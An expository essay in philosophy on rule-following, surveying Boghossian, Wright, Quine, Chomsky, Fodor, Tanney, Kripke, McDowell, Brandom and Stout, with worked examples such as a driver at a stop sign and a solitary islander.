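Boghossian reduces his problem to five claims that can't all be true: (1) people can follow rules; (2) following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it; (3) accepting a rule is being in a mental state, such as an intention, that has the rule as its content; (4) acting on such a state requires inferring what the rule calls for in the current situation; and (5) inferring is itself following a rule.

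Boghossian first considers giving up the claim about mental states. Wittgenstein says in section 219 that he obeys a rule "blindly", and Boghossian takes this to mean that in the most basic cases no mental state spells out what the rule requires. Accepting a rule would then presumably consist in having certain dispositions. Rosa could exercise a disposition to stop at stop signs without inferring anything, just as a fragile glass breaks without inferring anything.

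But Boghossian rejects dispositional accounts. He accepts Kripke's objections about mistakes and about cases too large for anyone to consider, and he adds another. If Rosa follows the rule, her acceptance of it explains both why she stops and why she is *disposed* to stop. Since nothing can explain itself, her acceptance can't be that disposition. A dispositionalist might reply that one disposition can explain another, as a glass's general fragility explains why it would break if someone dropped it in the kitchen. That seems right, but it doesn't show why stopping makes sense to Rosa.

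Boghossian thinks that moving from the person to her brain doesn't help. If a state of Rosa's brain represents the rule, her brain must infer what the rule requires at this junction, and the regress begins again. If the state doesn't represent the rule, it is just another disposition.

We also can't conclude that nobody follows rules. Boghossian thinks that deductive inference essentially involves following rules, so anyone who deduces that nobody follows rules has followed rules in doing so. He calls the result an antinomy, because we must make sense of rule-following and apparently can't. The only way out he sees is to accept as a basic fact that a general rule can be someone's reason for doing something in a particular case, without an inference connecting the rule to the case. He isn't sure that we can make sense of this either.

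The antinomy depends on the claim that inferring is following a rule, which Valaris rejects in *What Reasoning Might Be*. When someone reasons that Socrates is human, that if he is human he is mortal, and therefore that he is mortal, she is thinking about Socrates. But a rule of reasoning is about which beliefs a person may hold given her other beliefs, and it doesn't mention Socrates. She would need more reasoning to connect the rule with him, so the rule can't be what makes her reasoning possible.

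Valaris proposes that to reason is to rule out ways the world might be. This relies on an ability to tell whether a given statement would be true in a possibility we are considering. He compares this ability to recognizing Barack Obama in a crowd, which takes cognitive skill, though nobody infers that *this* is Obama from general knowledge of who Obama is.

If Valaris is right, Rosa can infer that she should stop without following a further rule, and Boghossian's regress never starts. Reiland finds this the most promising reply, because it seems overintellectual to suppose that we look to a rule for guidance whenever we infer something. He is less happy with Alexander Miller's suggestion that Rosa's intention and her awareness of the sign simply cause her to conclude that she should stop, with custom and training sustaining this causal connection. Reiland objects that Rosa takes her intention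 and the presence of the sign to *support* stopping, and doesn't just find one thought following another.

Valaris's reply would save the Intention View from Boghossian's regress, but it makes the view less ambitious. As Ryle would have agreed, Rosa can act on her intention only because she has a skill in applying general thoughts to particular cases, and this skill doesn't consist in having another rule in mind.

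### Following a rule without reasons

By 2007 Wright himself had come to think that intentions and inferences couldn't fully explain rule-following. *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (Wright 2007) begins with a case they do explain. A chess player knows that she may castle if neither her king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and neither the king nor any of those squares is under attack. She sees that all this is true and concludes that she may castle. Wright calls this the *modus ponens model* of rule-following, after the rule of logic that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p.

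The model works for castling because the player can separate the rule from the facts she applies it to. Someone who had never heard of castling could still check that the squares were empty. The model works for Rosa for the same reason, since someone who knew nothing about traffic law could still recognise a red octagon marked "STOP".

Wright then tests the model on the word "red". The rule would have to be that if a thing is so-and-so, it is correct to call it "red". But the only thing we can put in place of "so-and-so" is "red", so a speaker would need the concept of red *before* she could follow the rule for the word. Wright thinks this order is wrong. Like Wittgenstein, he believes that for many simple concepts, grasping the concept just is being able to use the word competently. A child learning her first colour words is learning the concepts too, unlike a traveller who can already think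 about red things and only needs the local name for them.

Wright acknowledges that many philosophers of mind would disagree, because they think people can have the concept first, in which case the rule for "red" isn't empty. But the model still wouldn't hold everywhere, because our speaker would have to apply her concept of red to what she sees, and she can't always do this by first applying another concept. Wright says that her thinking would be blind at this level too, though he leaves open whether it would involve following rules at all.

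He concludes that in basic cases people follow rules "without reasons". He means that someone who calls a tomato red has no separate knowledge of what the rule for "red" requires from which she could work out what to say. Her knowledge of the rule is simply her competence with the word. The claim isn't about how quickly people respond or what it feels like, since a strong chess player may castle in an instant and still have reasons for thinking that it is legal. Unlike a sugar cube dissolving in water, the person who calls the tomato red uses the word intentionally and is willing to accept correction.

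According to Wright, *all* rule-following involves basic cases like these. Rosa's reason for stopping is that there is a stop sign in front of her. But to recognise the sign, she has to rely at some point on abilities, such as telling red from other colours, for which she has no further reasons of this kind.

It is hard to see why Wright's basic cases should count as rule-following. He says that in these cases we are not really guided by anything, and he later remarks that judgements made for no reasons at all aren't the result of following rules. One could reasonably reply that he has described an ability that rule-following depends on, rather than a simple kind of rule-following.

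### Does speaking a language involve following rules?

In 2010, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss took the doubt further by denying that rules guide people when they speak. They hold that words get their meaning from how people use them, and that Wittgenstein came to think so too. According to Child, they argue that anyone who disagrees has to explain how following the rules of a language differs from merely conforming to them. They see only three possible responses, all of them bad: relying on ideas that Wittgenstein rejected, counting every regularity in behaviour as rule-following, or insisting on the distinction without saying anything informative about it.

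They think that Wright's account makes every regularity count as rule-following. To follow a rule, they say, is to treat it as a reason for what one does. So if people have no reasons for using words as they do at the basic level, they are not following rules at that level. They also point out that, according to Wittgenstein, people often misunderstand the grammar of their own language. They conclude that people who don't know what the rules are can't be treating them as reasons.

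Child replies with the example of reading the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knowing at once that it was wrong, though he couldn't say why. Later he worked out that "cometh" is an old singular form and that "people" needs a plural verb. Child thinks he was following this rule before he could state it, because he treated some uses of "cometh" as right and others as wrong. Similarly, a chess player who can't state the rules accurately may still be able to tell her opponent that a bishop isn't allowed to move like that. On this account, treating a rule as a rule takes a practical grasp of it, which a person can have while being confused about the rule in theory.

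Child also thinks that Glüer and Wikforss misunderstand what it means for reasons to run out. Suppose someone continues the series "996, 998, 1000" with 1002. His reason for writing 1002 is that the rule "add 2" requires it. If asked why he thinks the rule requires it, he can say that this is going on in the same way as before. If asked why it counts as going on in the same way, he has nothing more to say. But he still has his reason for writing 1002, even though he has run out of reasons for thinking that the rule requires it.

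This reply is convincing for "add 2", a rule that Child can state and intends to follow, but less so for "red". A speaker could say that she called the tomato red because the rule for "red" requires it, but if Wright is correct, this adds nothing to saying that she called it red because it *is* red. The "cometh" example shows that Child could tell right from wrong before he could state the rule, but Glüer and Wikforss could attribute this to long practice with English rather than guidance by a rule. Child admits that he can't explain following a rule without using related notions such as treating something as a rule. He sees nothing wrong with that, but Glüer and Wikforss would say that he has taken the uninformative option.

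Reiland suggests a position between the two. He thinks that speaking a language makes one *subject* to its rules, and that one can be subject to rules without following them and even while being mistaken about what they are. The rules of English make it incorrect to call a cucumber "red", whatever the speaker has in mind. Her own competence guides her when she speaks, and it may not match the rules. This explains how words can have correct and incorrect uses even if Glüer and Wikforss are right that rules don't guide us. It also fits Boghossian's example of Nora, whose belief was open to criticism under a rule that she wasn't following.

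People do sometimes have a rule in mind when they follow it. The Intention View fits a learner who mutters "stop at the stop sign" as she approaches the junction, and anyone who adopts a policy of answering emails at once. It fits Rosa less obviously after twenty years of driving, when she stops at the same sign while thinking about dinner. She would still give the rule as her reason if someone asked, and she would be annoyed with herself if she rolled over the line, so perhaps she has a tacit intention to obey it. But nobody has yet explained tacit intentions well, and even a tacit intention would depend on abilities that she exercises without consulting rules. Having the rule in mind is therefore at most one way of following it. On Tanney's account, someone with enough training can act in accordance with instructions without first working out how they apply, while staying alert to mistakes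 and able to justify what she does.

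## Is it enough that an inner representation of the rule causes the behaviour?

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", but few of them could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Many linguists and cognitive scientists nevertheless think that speakers follow such rules. On this view, which philosophers often call *cognitivism*, a speaker's brain contains representations of the rules, and these help produce what she says even though she is unaware of them. Likewise, Rosa could follow the rule about stop signs while thinking about dinner, as long as something in her encodes the rule and helps make her brake.

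### Quine on fitting and guiding

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted whether anyone had given this idea a clear sense. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one that leans on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that the two systems have different rules but are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that they count exactly the same strings of words as English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old system and boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, but they all end up sounding alike.

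Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if it causes that behaviour and he knows the rule and can state it. Both systems also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them. Fitting a rule in Quine's sense is therefore the same as conforming to it, and being guided by a rule is a strict kind of following it.

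The linguist Noam Chomsky wanted something in between. As Quine describes the view, native speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so a grammar can be wrong about them even if it picks out exactly the right sentences. Quine agrees that people must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, because they can produce endlessly many sentences and can't have learned each one separately. But he is puzzled by the idea that they unconsciously prefer one set of rules to another that would yield all the same sentences.

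One grammar might form "Mary ate cake" by adding "Mary" to the unit "ate cake", while another adds "cake" to the unit "Mary ate". If both grammars accept the same sentences, what would make one of them right? Quine says it's no use asking native speakers which units are the real ones, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. Chomsky also can't say that any rival grammar would be hopelessly complicated, because then a linguist could choose the simplest grammar that fits without needing to claim anything about what speakers have in mind.

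Quine's puzzle is in one way harder than Kripke's, because Quine's two grammars count exactly the same strings as sentences. Addition and quaddition give different answers for 68 and 57, so we can at least ask what Jones would have said. Quine concludes that if one of the grammars implicitly guides a speaker, she must have some other disposition that shows it, perhaps a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences. For example, English speakers readily shorten "Mary ate cake and Tom ate cake" to "Mary ate cake and so did Tom". The words "so did" replace "ate cake", which is some reason to think that speakers treat "ate cake" as a unit.

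### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky treats the choice between the grammars as an ordinary scientific question, on which linguists can look for more data. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), he argues that even facts about Japanese can help decide between two grammars of English, because he thinks all children are born with the same language faculty. McNally and McNally explain in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence* that this faculty contains principles that hold for every language and *parameters* that a child's experience sets. One parameter fixes whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. So if a grammar of English relies on a principle that would make Japanese impossible to learn, this is evidence against the grammar, however well it fits English.

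In *Quine and Chomsky*, King rejects the general view that Chomsky answered Quine successfully. King recommends Michael Devitt's approach, which distinguishes the rules that describe how the sentences of a language are structured from the rules by which speakers process them. Chomsky seems right that evidence could favour one grammar over another, but Devitt's distinction shows that this isn't enough to establish cognitivism. Even if "ate cake" is a unit in English, speakers' brains may handle such units well without representing the rules of grammar.

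Kripke saw that his sceptical argument also threatened Chomsky's linguistics, which explains what people say by the rules they have grasped. McNally and McNally give the example of a speaker who has always put verbs before their objects and suddenly says "I the book to John gave". He insists that he is going on as before. Perhaps his word-order parameter was always set so that verbs come first except when he is talking about a book. Everything he said until now fits this setting as well as the normal one, and McNally and McNally conclude that Chomsky can't identify a state of the speaker that amounts to having the normal setting.

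Their argument is about evidence, and Chomsky could reply that there may be a fact about how the parameter is set even if past speech doesn't reveal it. But he would still have to explain what makes a brain state the normal setting rather than the deviant one, and a sceptic like Kripke would say that a description of the brain alone can't explain this.

Chomsky also denies that such rules tell anyone how to behave. The rules of Jones's language, he says, "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do", since she might have good reasons to break them and they would still be her rules. He thinks visitors who say "he went to symphony" are following different rules from ours, and that it makes no more sense to ask which rules are correct than to ask whether English or French is. McNally and McNally object that if any utterance can accord with some private rule, nobody ever says anything incorrectly.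 Their objection goes too far if Jones already has a definite rule, because she can then make a slip by her own standard. But Kripke's sceptic asks whether she has a definite rule at all.

### Fodor's criterion

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor offered a test for unconscious rule-following. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* summarises the theory behind it as the view that the brain is a computer and thinking is a causal process that operates on inner representations according to their form. Fodor thought that psychologists' best accounts of choosing, perceiving and learning a language all needed such representations. To make a choice, for example, a person works out what she could do, predicts the probable results of each option, ranks the results and picks an option accordingly. She can't do any of this unless she can represent options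 she hasn't taken.

Fodor imagines a critic who says that if animals and people unconsciously follow rules, we might as well say that planets follow Kepler's laws. He answers, in a passage Tanney quotes, that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of that rule is one of the causes of its behaviour. Nothing in a planet encodes Kepler's laws and makes the planet turn, so a planet only conforms to them. This criterion gives Chomsky the middle position that Quine found obscure. A rule can guide a speaker who cannot state it, if something in her represents the rule and helps to cause what she says.

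But it also invites a regress like Ryle's. Fodor thinks that a child who learns the English words "is a chair" must represent, in a language she already understands, which things they are true of. If she understands that inner language only by representing the meanings of its words in yet another language, she can never begin to learn the English words.

Fodor's solution relies on a comparison with computers. A computer has to translate its programmer's instructions into machine code before it can carry them out. It doesn't have to translate the machine code, because engineers have built it so that each formula of the code corresponds to a physical state or operation. The laws of physics then ensure that the machine does what the code requires. In Tanney's reading, Fodor thinks the computer *follows* its program but merely acts *in accordance with* its machine code. A child could likewise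 learn English by using an innate inner language. She wouldn't need to consult the rules of the inner language, since it would be enough that her use of it always conformed to them.

Daniel Dennett had doubts about other parts of Fodor's book, but he welcomed this idea in a review reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). Theories of inner messages have often seemed to require a *homunculus*, a little person in the head who reads the messages and would need a mind of his own. Dennett points out that in a computer a command to dig goes "straight to the shovel", through a lot of switching machinery but without anyone to understand and obey it. A psychologist can divide a difficult task among less intelligent homunculi, and divide their tasks again, until the remaining tasks are so simple that a switch could do them and no homunculus is needed.

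### Tanney's objections

Tanney thinks Fodor chose a bad example. Nobody can follow Kepler's laws, so a planet's failure to follow them shows nothing about what following a rule takes. This is correct, but Fodor can easily find a better example. If a toddler moves a bishop diagonally by luck, the move accords with a genuine rule of chess, and Fodor can say that the toddler isn't following the rule because nothing in her represents it.

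Her next objection is more serious. People who consult a rule can misread it or apply it to the wrong case, and Tanney thinks this possibility is part of following a rule. But to stop the regress, Fodor has to say that the inner mechanism carries out its rules automatically, so it can't misread or misapply them unless it breaks down. Tanney asks why we would have brains that consult rules they are bound to obey, rather than brains that just come to do what the rules require.

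Fodor could reply that an agent who obeys a rule mechanically can still make some kinds of mistake. Suppose Rosa's brain encodes "if there is a stop sign, stop", and the mechanism that carries out this instruction works perfectly. She might still misapply the rule by braking for a red octagonal advertisement. Tanney could answer that we call this a mistake because we measure Rosa's driving against the rules of the road, and we would do the same whatever her brain contained. The encoded rule may explain why she braked, but it doesn't seem to make braking there a mistake.

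Cognitivists can also look for a standard of correctness in the mechanism itself. Robb (2014), reviewing Tanney's *Rules, Reason, and Self-Knowledge*, suggests that they appeal to *proper function*. A heart that flutters breaks no law of physics, but it fails to do what hearts are for. Similarly, the brain may contain a mechanism whose function is to make verbs agree with their subjects. When a tired speaker says "the key to the cabinets are missing", this mechanism has malfunctioned, and we don't need a second rule to explain why this counts as a failure. If such functions are natural facts, as Ruth Millikan and others hold, cognitivists can describe errors in purely causal terms and stop the regress.

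Tanney knows of this proposal and rejects it, and Robb himself raises a problem with it. If proper function can explain how behaviour goes right or wrong, we could apply it directly to what people say and do, without mentioning inner rules. Robb thinks cognitivists should reply, mostly on empirical grounds, that this stops the explanation too early. That may be so, but then the case for inner rules has to come from evidence about how brains work, since the possibility of error no longer requires them. Proper function also explains only part of what Tanney was asking for, because something can malfunction, as a fluttering heart does, without misunderstanding anything.

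### Does following collapse into conforming?

Tanney concludes that Fodor's theory destroys the distinction it relies on, between following a rule and merely conforming to it. Fodor needs the inner rules to be ones that the organism really follows, so he has to explain what makes a pattern of brain activity represent a rule. If it represents a rule only because something in the brain interprets it, the theory again requires a homunculus. If it represents a rule just because someone *could* interpret it that way, the causal process would run in the same way without the interpretation, and the organism would merely conform to the rule. Dennett had said that only fussiness about words could make anyone deny that computers contain real representations. Tanney replies that the whole theory depends on whether they do.

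Her argument is too quick about the causes, because an encoding can explain much of what a system does even if nobody reads it. A barrel organ plays a tune because of the pins on its barrel. Moving a pin changes one note, and fitting another barrel changes the tune. Wind chimes that happened to sound the same notes would contain no such encoding. So a system that contains an encoding of what it does really differs from one whose behaviour merely fits the same description. If one of Quine's grammars were encoded in this way in the brains of English speakers, and the other were not, that would be a discovery about them.

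The barrel organ also makes it doubtful that Fodor's criterion is enough for following a rule. The pins encode the tune and cause the notes, but the organ isn't following the tune as a pianist follows a score. Fodor could add that the representation must belong to a creature with beliefs and preferences, but this version would also face a problem if Boghossian's malicious scientist programmed his victim by implanting an encoding of the email rule. A representation of the rule would then cause the replies, and the victim would have plenty of beliefs and preferences, but the rule wouldn't be the victim's own reason for replying. Fodor would have to say how the representation must be connected to the rest of a person's mind before she counts as following the rule, and the computer comparison doesn't explain this.

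### The causes of intelligent behaviour

Fodor accuses Ryle of confusing two questions. We can ask what makes Wheaties, an American cereal, "the breakfast of champions", and the answer is that a good number of champions eat it. We can also ask what causes this, and the answer may have to do with vitamins. Similarly, even if philosophers discover what it means to call an action intelligent, psychologists can still look for the mental processes that produce it.

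Tanney replies that champions may eat Wheaties for reasons unrelated to its vitamins, such as because the company pays them to endorse it or gives it away at sporting events. She also imagines a Martian anthropologist who studies a penny in his laboratory to find out why it can buy things. He won't find the answer in the metal, because the penny's purchasing power depends on banks and shops. Someone who examines a brain to find out why a person's actions make sense in light of her beliefs may also be looking in the wrong place.

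Tanney finds a further gap in Fodor's case. Fodor admits that angels might act rationally by reflex, without going through the steps of a decision, and that a person could go through all the steps and still act irrationally, for example if her beliefs were superstitious. But he thinks something like these steps may be *empirically* necessary for human beings. Tanney asks what reason we have to believe this. The model seemed plausible at first because everyone is familiar with deliberation. But Fodor replaces deliberation with automatic processes that have little in common with it, so he can't rely on that plausibility.

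The same goes for language. When critics ask why we need an inner language to explain how children learn English, Fodor answers that English is learned and the inner language is innate. Tanney says this assumes that children learn by forming and testing hypotheses about what words mean, when they may instead learn through training and practice, helped by an innate ability to catch on to similarities. The philosopher Georges Rey mocks explanations that stop so early, saying we could equally claim that lightning has a natural capacity to burn what it strikes and never ask how. Tanney answers that Ryle and Wittgenstein gave arguments that explanations by rules have limits.

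Tanney is right that Fodor doesn't show that there must be inner rules, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Robb points out that something has to move people's bodies, even if we cite their reasons to make sense of what they do and not to name its causes. A norm can't move an arm, because that takes energy. People's movements are also finely adjusted to a complicated world, and Robb thinks inner representations might turn out to be the best explanation of this. The comparison with the penny doesn't help Tanney here, because a penny doesn't adjust what it does to its surroundings. A speaker changes her next word when her listener frowns, and it is reasonable to ask what goes on inside her when she does.

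Answering Robb's question might still not tell us who is following a rule. Suppose scientists discovered that Karen's brain encodes the rule for ordering adjectives, while Mette's contains only a large set of habits. Both say "a big red balloon", and both wince and correct themselves if they accidentally say "a red big balloon". The discovery would help explain how each of them orders adjectives, but it would give their English teacher no reason to give Mette a lower mark.

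## Must a rule-follower belong to a practice or a community?

Mette's English teacher would mark "a red big balloon" wrong because English speakers don't say it, whatever is in Mette's brain. This suggests that at least part of what makes her a rule-follower lies outside her, in an activity she shares with other people. In his later work, Wittgenstein did more than anyone to encourage this idea, although his readers still disagree about whether he thought a rule-follower needs other people.

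### Customs and bedrock

In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how a signpost is connected to what a walker does when she sees it. One answer is that training has taught her to react to it in a certain way, but this only gives the cause of her reaction. He adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In the next section he says that following a rule, giving an order and playing chess are all customs, and that there can't have been just one occasion on which someone followed a rule. Morelli (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Habit and Custom*, points out that both sections use the German word *Gepflogenheit*, and that Wittgenstein has other words, such as *Gewohnheit*, which translators also render as "habit" or "custom".

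In section 200, Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe that has no games who sit down at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game. If we saw them, we would say they were playing chess. But suppose that instead they yell and stamp their feet, in a way that suitable rules would translate into legal chess moves. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to say that they are playing a game. Their yells and stamps conform to the rules of chess under the translation, but they don't teach chess, complain about illegal moves or care who wins.

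He applies the same idea to intentions in section 337, where he says that nobody could intend to play chess if the technique of playing it did not exist. Even if the Intention View is right that Rosa follows the rule about stop signs by intending to stop at them, she may be able to have that intention only because there is a custom of using stop signs.

In section 202 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. He concludes that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it. If whatever seemed right to Rosa were right, she could never make a mistake, and the word "right" would not distinguish correct applications of the rule from incorrect ones.

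Justifications eventually run out. Wittgenstein compares someone who has reached that point to a man whose spade has hit bedrock and bends back. Such a person is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do" (217). Mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein thinks our language depends on this kind of agreement (240). If the people in a village kept getting different lengths for the same table, their use of rulers would hardly count as measuring. People agree in a "form of life", he says, which includes agreeing in most of their everyday judgements. What they then say in their shared language is true or false, and he denies that majority opinion decides which (241–242).

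### Kripke's community

Kripke finds an answer to his sceptic in these remarks. He concedes that no fact about Jones, considered on her own, makes it true that she means addition by "+". He asks instead when people are entitled to *say* that she does. Jones may say so herself when she feels confident that she can answer new problems, though others may correct her. Her grocer may say so if her answers agree often enough with the ones he would give and he can see the rest as slips in adding. A child has to get enough sums right before her teacher says she can add. If she later starts to answer 5 to problems like 68 + 57 and won't accept correction, people stop crediting her with adding.

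Crediting people with following a rule is useful because people rely on one another. When Jones asks for five apples, she expects the grocer to count the way she does. Kripke treats their agreement as a brute fact, and holds that because of it people have a use for saying that Jones and the grocer mean the same thing. This reverses the natural explanation, which is that they agree because they have both grasped the same rules.

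On this view, Jones only has to give the expected answers, or at least accept correction, whatever is in her head. More is required of other people, who have to agree with one another and keep checking. Following a rule then comes very close to conforming to it as far as anyone can tell. Pettit objects in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* that this makes "following a rule" only an honorific, a way of approving of someone who fits in without implying that she is trying to get anything right. Lena's case supports him. Her teacher was entitled to credit her with "add 2" until she wrote 1004 after 1000, and can now say that Lena was never following it. But if no fact about Lena made the earlier judgement false, it is hard to see what the teacher has found out.

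### Alone on an island

Suppose Ines has survived alone on an island since before she could speak. Every morning she cuts a notch in a tree, and she makes every seventh notch long. She checks the notches against a row of seven shells. One morning she finds that she has cut eight short notches in succession. She scowls and lengthens the seventh. No one else has ever seen the tree. Is she following a rule?

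Kripke says we can credit Ines with following a rule, and that when we do, we take her into our community and apply our own tests to her. He rules out crediting a person with a rule while considering her *in isolation*, and this applies equally to someone in a crowded city. His answer sounds evasive to anyone who wants to know whether Ines was following a rule before a ship arrived, because his solution only concerns when people may say such things. On the usual reading, there is no further fact about Ines for them to get right.

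Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Philosophical Investigations*, give a more straightforward yes to the question of whether a solitary person can follow a rule. In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), they argue that "practice" in section 202 contrasts with merely thinking one is following a rule, not with being alone. They can point out that Wittgenstein asks in section 199 whether only one person could follow a rule, and only once in his life, but that his answer rules out only the single occasion. In their view, other people must be able to learn a practice, but nobody else has to take part in it. So Ines needs nothing from others, but her way of going on must be regular, and complex enough to show that she treats the shells as a standard for her notches.

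Section 243 also supports them. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012) summarises its opening remark that people can give themselves orders, obey them, and blame and punish themselves. Wittgenstein contrasts this with a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, and he goes on to attack this second kind of privacy. Ines's shells are in plain view, and a visitor could learn to use them in an afternoon.

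Norman Malcolm, a student and friend of Wittgenstein's, disagreed. He argued in 1989 that Robinson Crusoe could follow rules on his island because he took his English upbringing with him, and that someone who had been alone from birth could not. Malcolm could cite Wittgenstein's emphasis on customs and institutions, and the caveman in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* who draws regular patterns of dots and dashes on a wall to amuse himself. Wittgenstein says that the caveman isn't following the general expression of a rule, even though we could write one down that fits his patterns.

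The caveman differs from Ines because he only produces a pattern, whereas she compares hers with something and corrects it. That seems enough to separate what looks right to her from what is right. A defender of the community view will answer that nothing shows whether she is using the shells correctly. Next month she might check them in a new way that seems to her just like the old one. This is true, but a whole village could also drift from one way of checking to another without noticing.

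### When everyone is wrong

If an individual's answer is correct when the community accepts it, we still need an account of what makes the community's answer correct. *Rules as constitutive practices defined by correlated equilibria* (Matthíasson, 2022) quotes a typical objection from Anandi Hattiangadi. Everyone might be disposed to call certain things "square" that aren't. A theory on which communal acceptance determines correctness would imply that these things are correctly called "square", so the community could never make a mistake. Boghossian gives a similar example, in which a cow looks so much like a horse that anyone who saw it would call it a horse.

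Wright had accepted something like this consequence in 1980, when he wrote that the community has no authority above it and so no standard to meet. Kripke tried to avoid it. He denied that the sum of two numbers is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would answer, because this would be a dispositional theory of the whole community and would face the old objections about mistakes. He explains when people may *credit* Jones with adding, but doesn't claim that 125 is the right answer because they give it. He therefore has no account of what makes 125 the right answer.

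### McDowell on what lies below bedrock

McDowell thinks both Kripke and Wright went wrong by trying to describe rule-following in terms that don't already mention correctness. In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), he describes two dangers. One is to suppose that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, which leads to a regress because each interpretation needs another. The other is to suppose that, at the most basic level, people just make noises, share dispositions and feel that they must go on as they do. On that picture no answer is right or wrong, and agreement only hides this, because a group of people who react alike has no more of a rule to follow than one person does.

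McDowell argues that a reaction can be "blind", in the sense that no interpretation guides it, and still be a case of following a rule, because it belongs to a custom. A walker who knows about signposts sees that one points to the left, without first seeing a piece of wood and then working out what it means. According to McDowell, this is what Wittgenstein meant by a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Someone who insists on describing the scene without mentioning what people are supposed to do at the signpost will not find the rule, because his description leaves it out.

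McDowell therefore requires the walker to have learned the custom and to be able to act on the sign without interpreting it. Others must share the custom and bring newcomers into it, but they don't have to approve each of her turns. Sillari, in *Rule-following as Coordination*, mentions McDowell's admission that understanding remains "precarious and contingent", since nothing guarantees that people will go on understanding one another.

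This explains how Jones could be right when her neighbours are wrong. She has learned the rule for adding, which determines what comes next, and the neighbours may have misapplied it. But the explanation doesn't help us identify which creatures have learned a custom. If we aren't sure whether Ines or a clever parrot is following a rule or only reacting, McDowell can tell us that a rule-follower understands what the rule requires, but we still need to know what would count as evidence of that understanding.

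### Brandom on treating performances as correct

The American philosopher Robert Brandom agrees with McDowell that norms don't reduce to anything else, but he says more about what people do when they live by them. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the aim of his book *Making It Explicit* (1994) as making social norms, rather than representation, the basic notion in the theory of meaning. Brandom begins by rejecting two ideas about what norms are.

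*Regulism* is Brandom's name for the idea that norms are always explicit rules, so that acting correctly means doing what some statement says. This idea leads back to Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations. Some norms must therefore exist in what people do before anyone puts them into words.

*Regularism* is the idea that these implicit norms are just regularities, so that acting incorrectly means breaking a pattern. But, as *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains, behaviour fits infinitely many patterns, just as Jones's past answers fitted both adding and quadding. Whatever she did next would fit some pattern, so nothing would count as a mistake. Brandom calls this problem *gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit oneself.

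Brandom's alternative starts from how people *treat* what others do. In one of his examples, a community without language lets people into a certain hut only if they carry a particular kind of leaf. If someone enters without one, the others beat him with sticks. They have a norm about the hut, although none of them could state it. The punishment may instead change only what the offender is entitled to do, such as whether he may attend the weekly festival. Understanding that penalty requires understanding a norm about festivals.

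If incorrect behaviour just meant behaviour that people in fact punish, this would be regularism again, because the pattern of punishments fits many descriptions. Brandom therefore adds that punishing can itself be correct or incorrect. If the hut-dwellers beat a man because they failed to notice his leaf, they have punished him incorrectly. Any assessment can itself be assessed, and Brandom accepts that no level of the explanation is free of norms. He also objects to talk of what "the community" accepts, because he thinks it is individual members who assess one another and hold one another to account.

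On Brandom's view, each member of a community must be able not only to keep the rule but also to treat performances, including his own, as right or wrong. He also needs others who treat his performances that way. A door that opens only for people carrying the right leaf keeps out everyone the rule excludes, but it doesn't treat anyone as having done wrong.

*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* questions whether Brandom has escaped gerrymandering. We have to be able to say what attitude the hut-dwellers are taking when they pick up their sticks, but their behaviour alone fits many different attitudes. McCullagh argues more generally that the paradox of section 201 has a counterpart about practices, so the paradox gives us no reason to prefer practices to rules when we explain what makes language correct. This seems right, since the history of arithmetic fits a practice of adding and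 also one of quadding with very large numbers. Brandom can reply that he never promised to describe practices in purely behavioural terms, but then his view is closer to McDowell's than the hut example suggests.

### Does acknowledging a rule come between the rule and the act?

Brandom credits part of his view to Kant, who wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of laws. Brandom takes this to mean that a rule affects what people do through their acknowledgement of it. Stout, in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, thinks this makes the problem worse, because we wanted to understand how a rule is related to an action, and putting an acknowledgement between them gives us two relations to understand. If the step from Rosa's acknowledgement to her braking is ordinary causation, then the role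 of reason ends before her foot moves. If the step is something more, it is what we needed to explain in the first place, and mentioning her acknowledgement doesn't explain it.

Stout suggests a different way of reading Kant. A piece of iron in damp air is *sensitive* to the moisture and *subject* to the rule that damp iron rusts, but it isn't sensitive to the rule. If scientists wrote a different rule in their textbooks, the iron would go on rusting as before. A rational agent changes what she does when the rules change. Stout explains this by saying that her behaviour is subject to a second-order rule to do what the rules require. Respecting the rules just is behaving in this way, so it isn't a separate cause of her action. Stout requires this sensitivity of her, and the rules must also exist somewhere for her to be sensitive to, for example in a rulebook or in other people's conventions.

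This describes many rule-followers well, but it has trouble with people whose knowledge of the rules is out of date. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Suppose Nils missed the news and drove on the left that morning. He was following a rule, though it was no longer in force, and what he did depended on which rule he *thought* was in force. Stout allows that rule-followers have attitudes towards rules, and could say that Nils was sensitive to them in general but badly informed. It is still hard to explain why he drove on the left without appealing, as Brandom would, to his own view of the rules.

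### Pettit's genealogy

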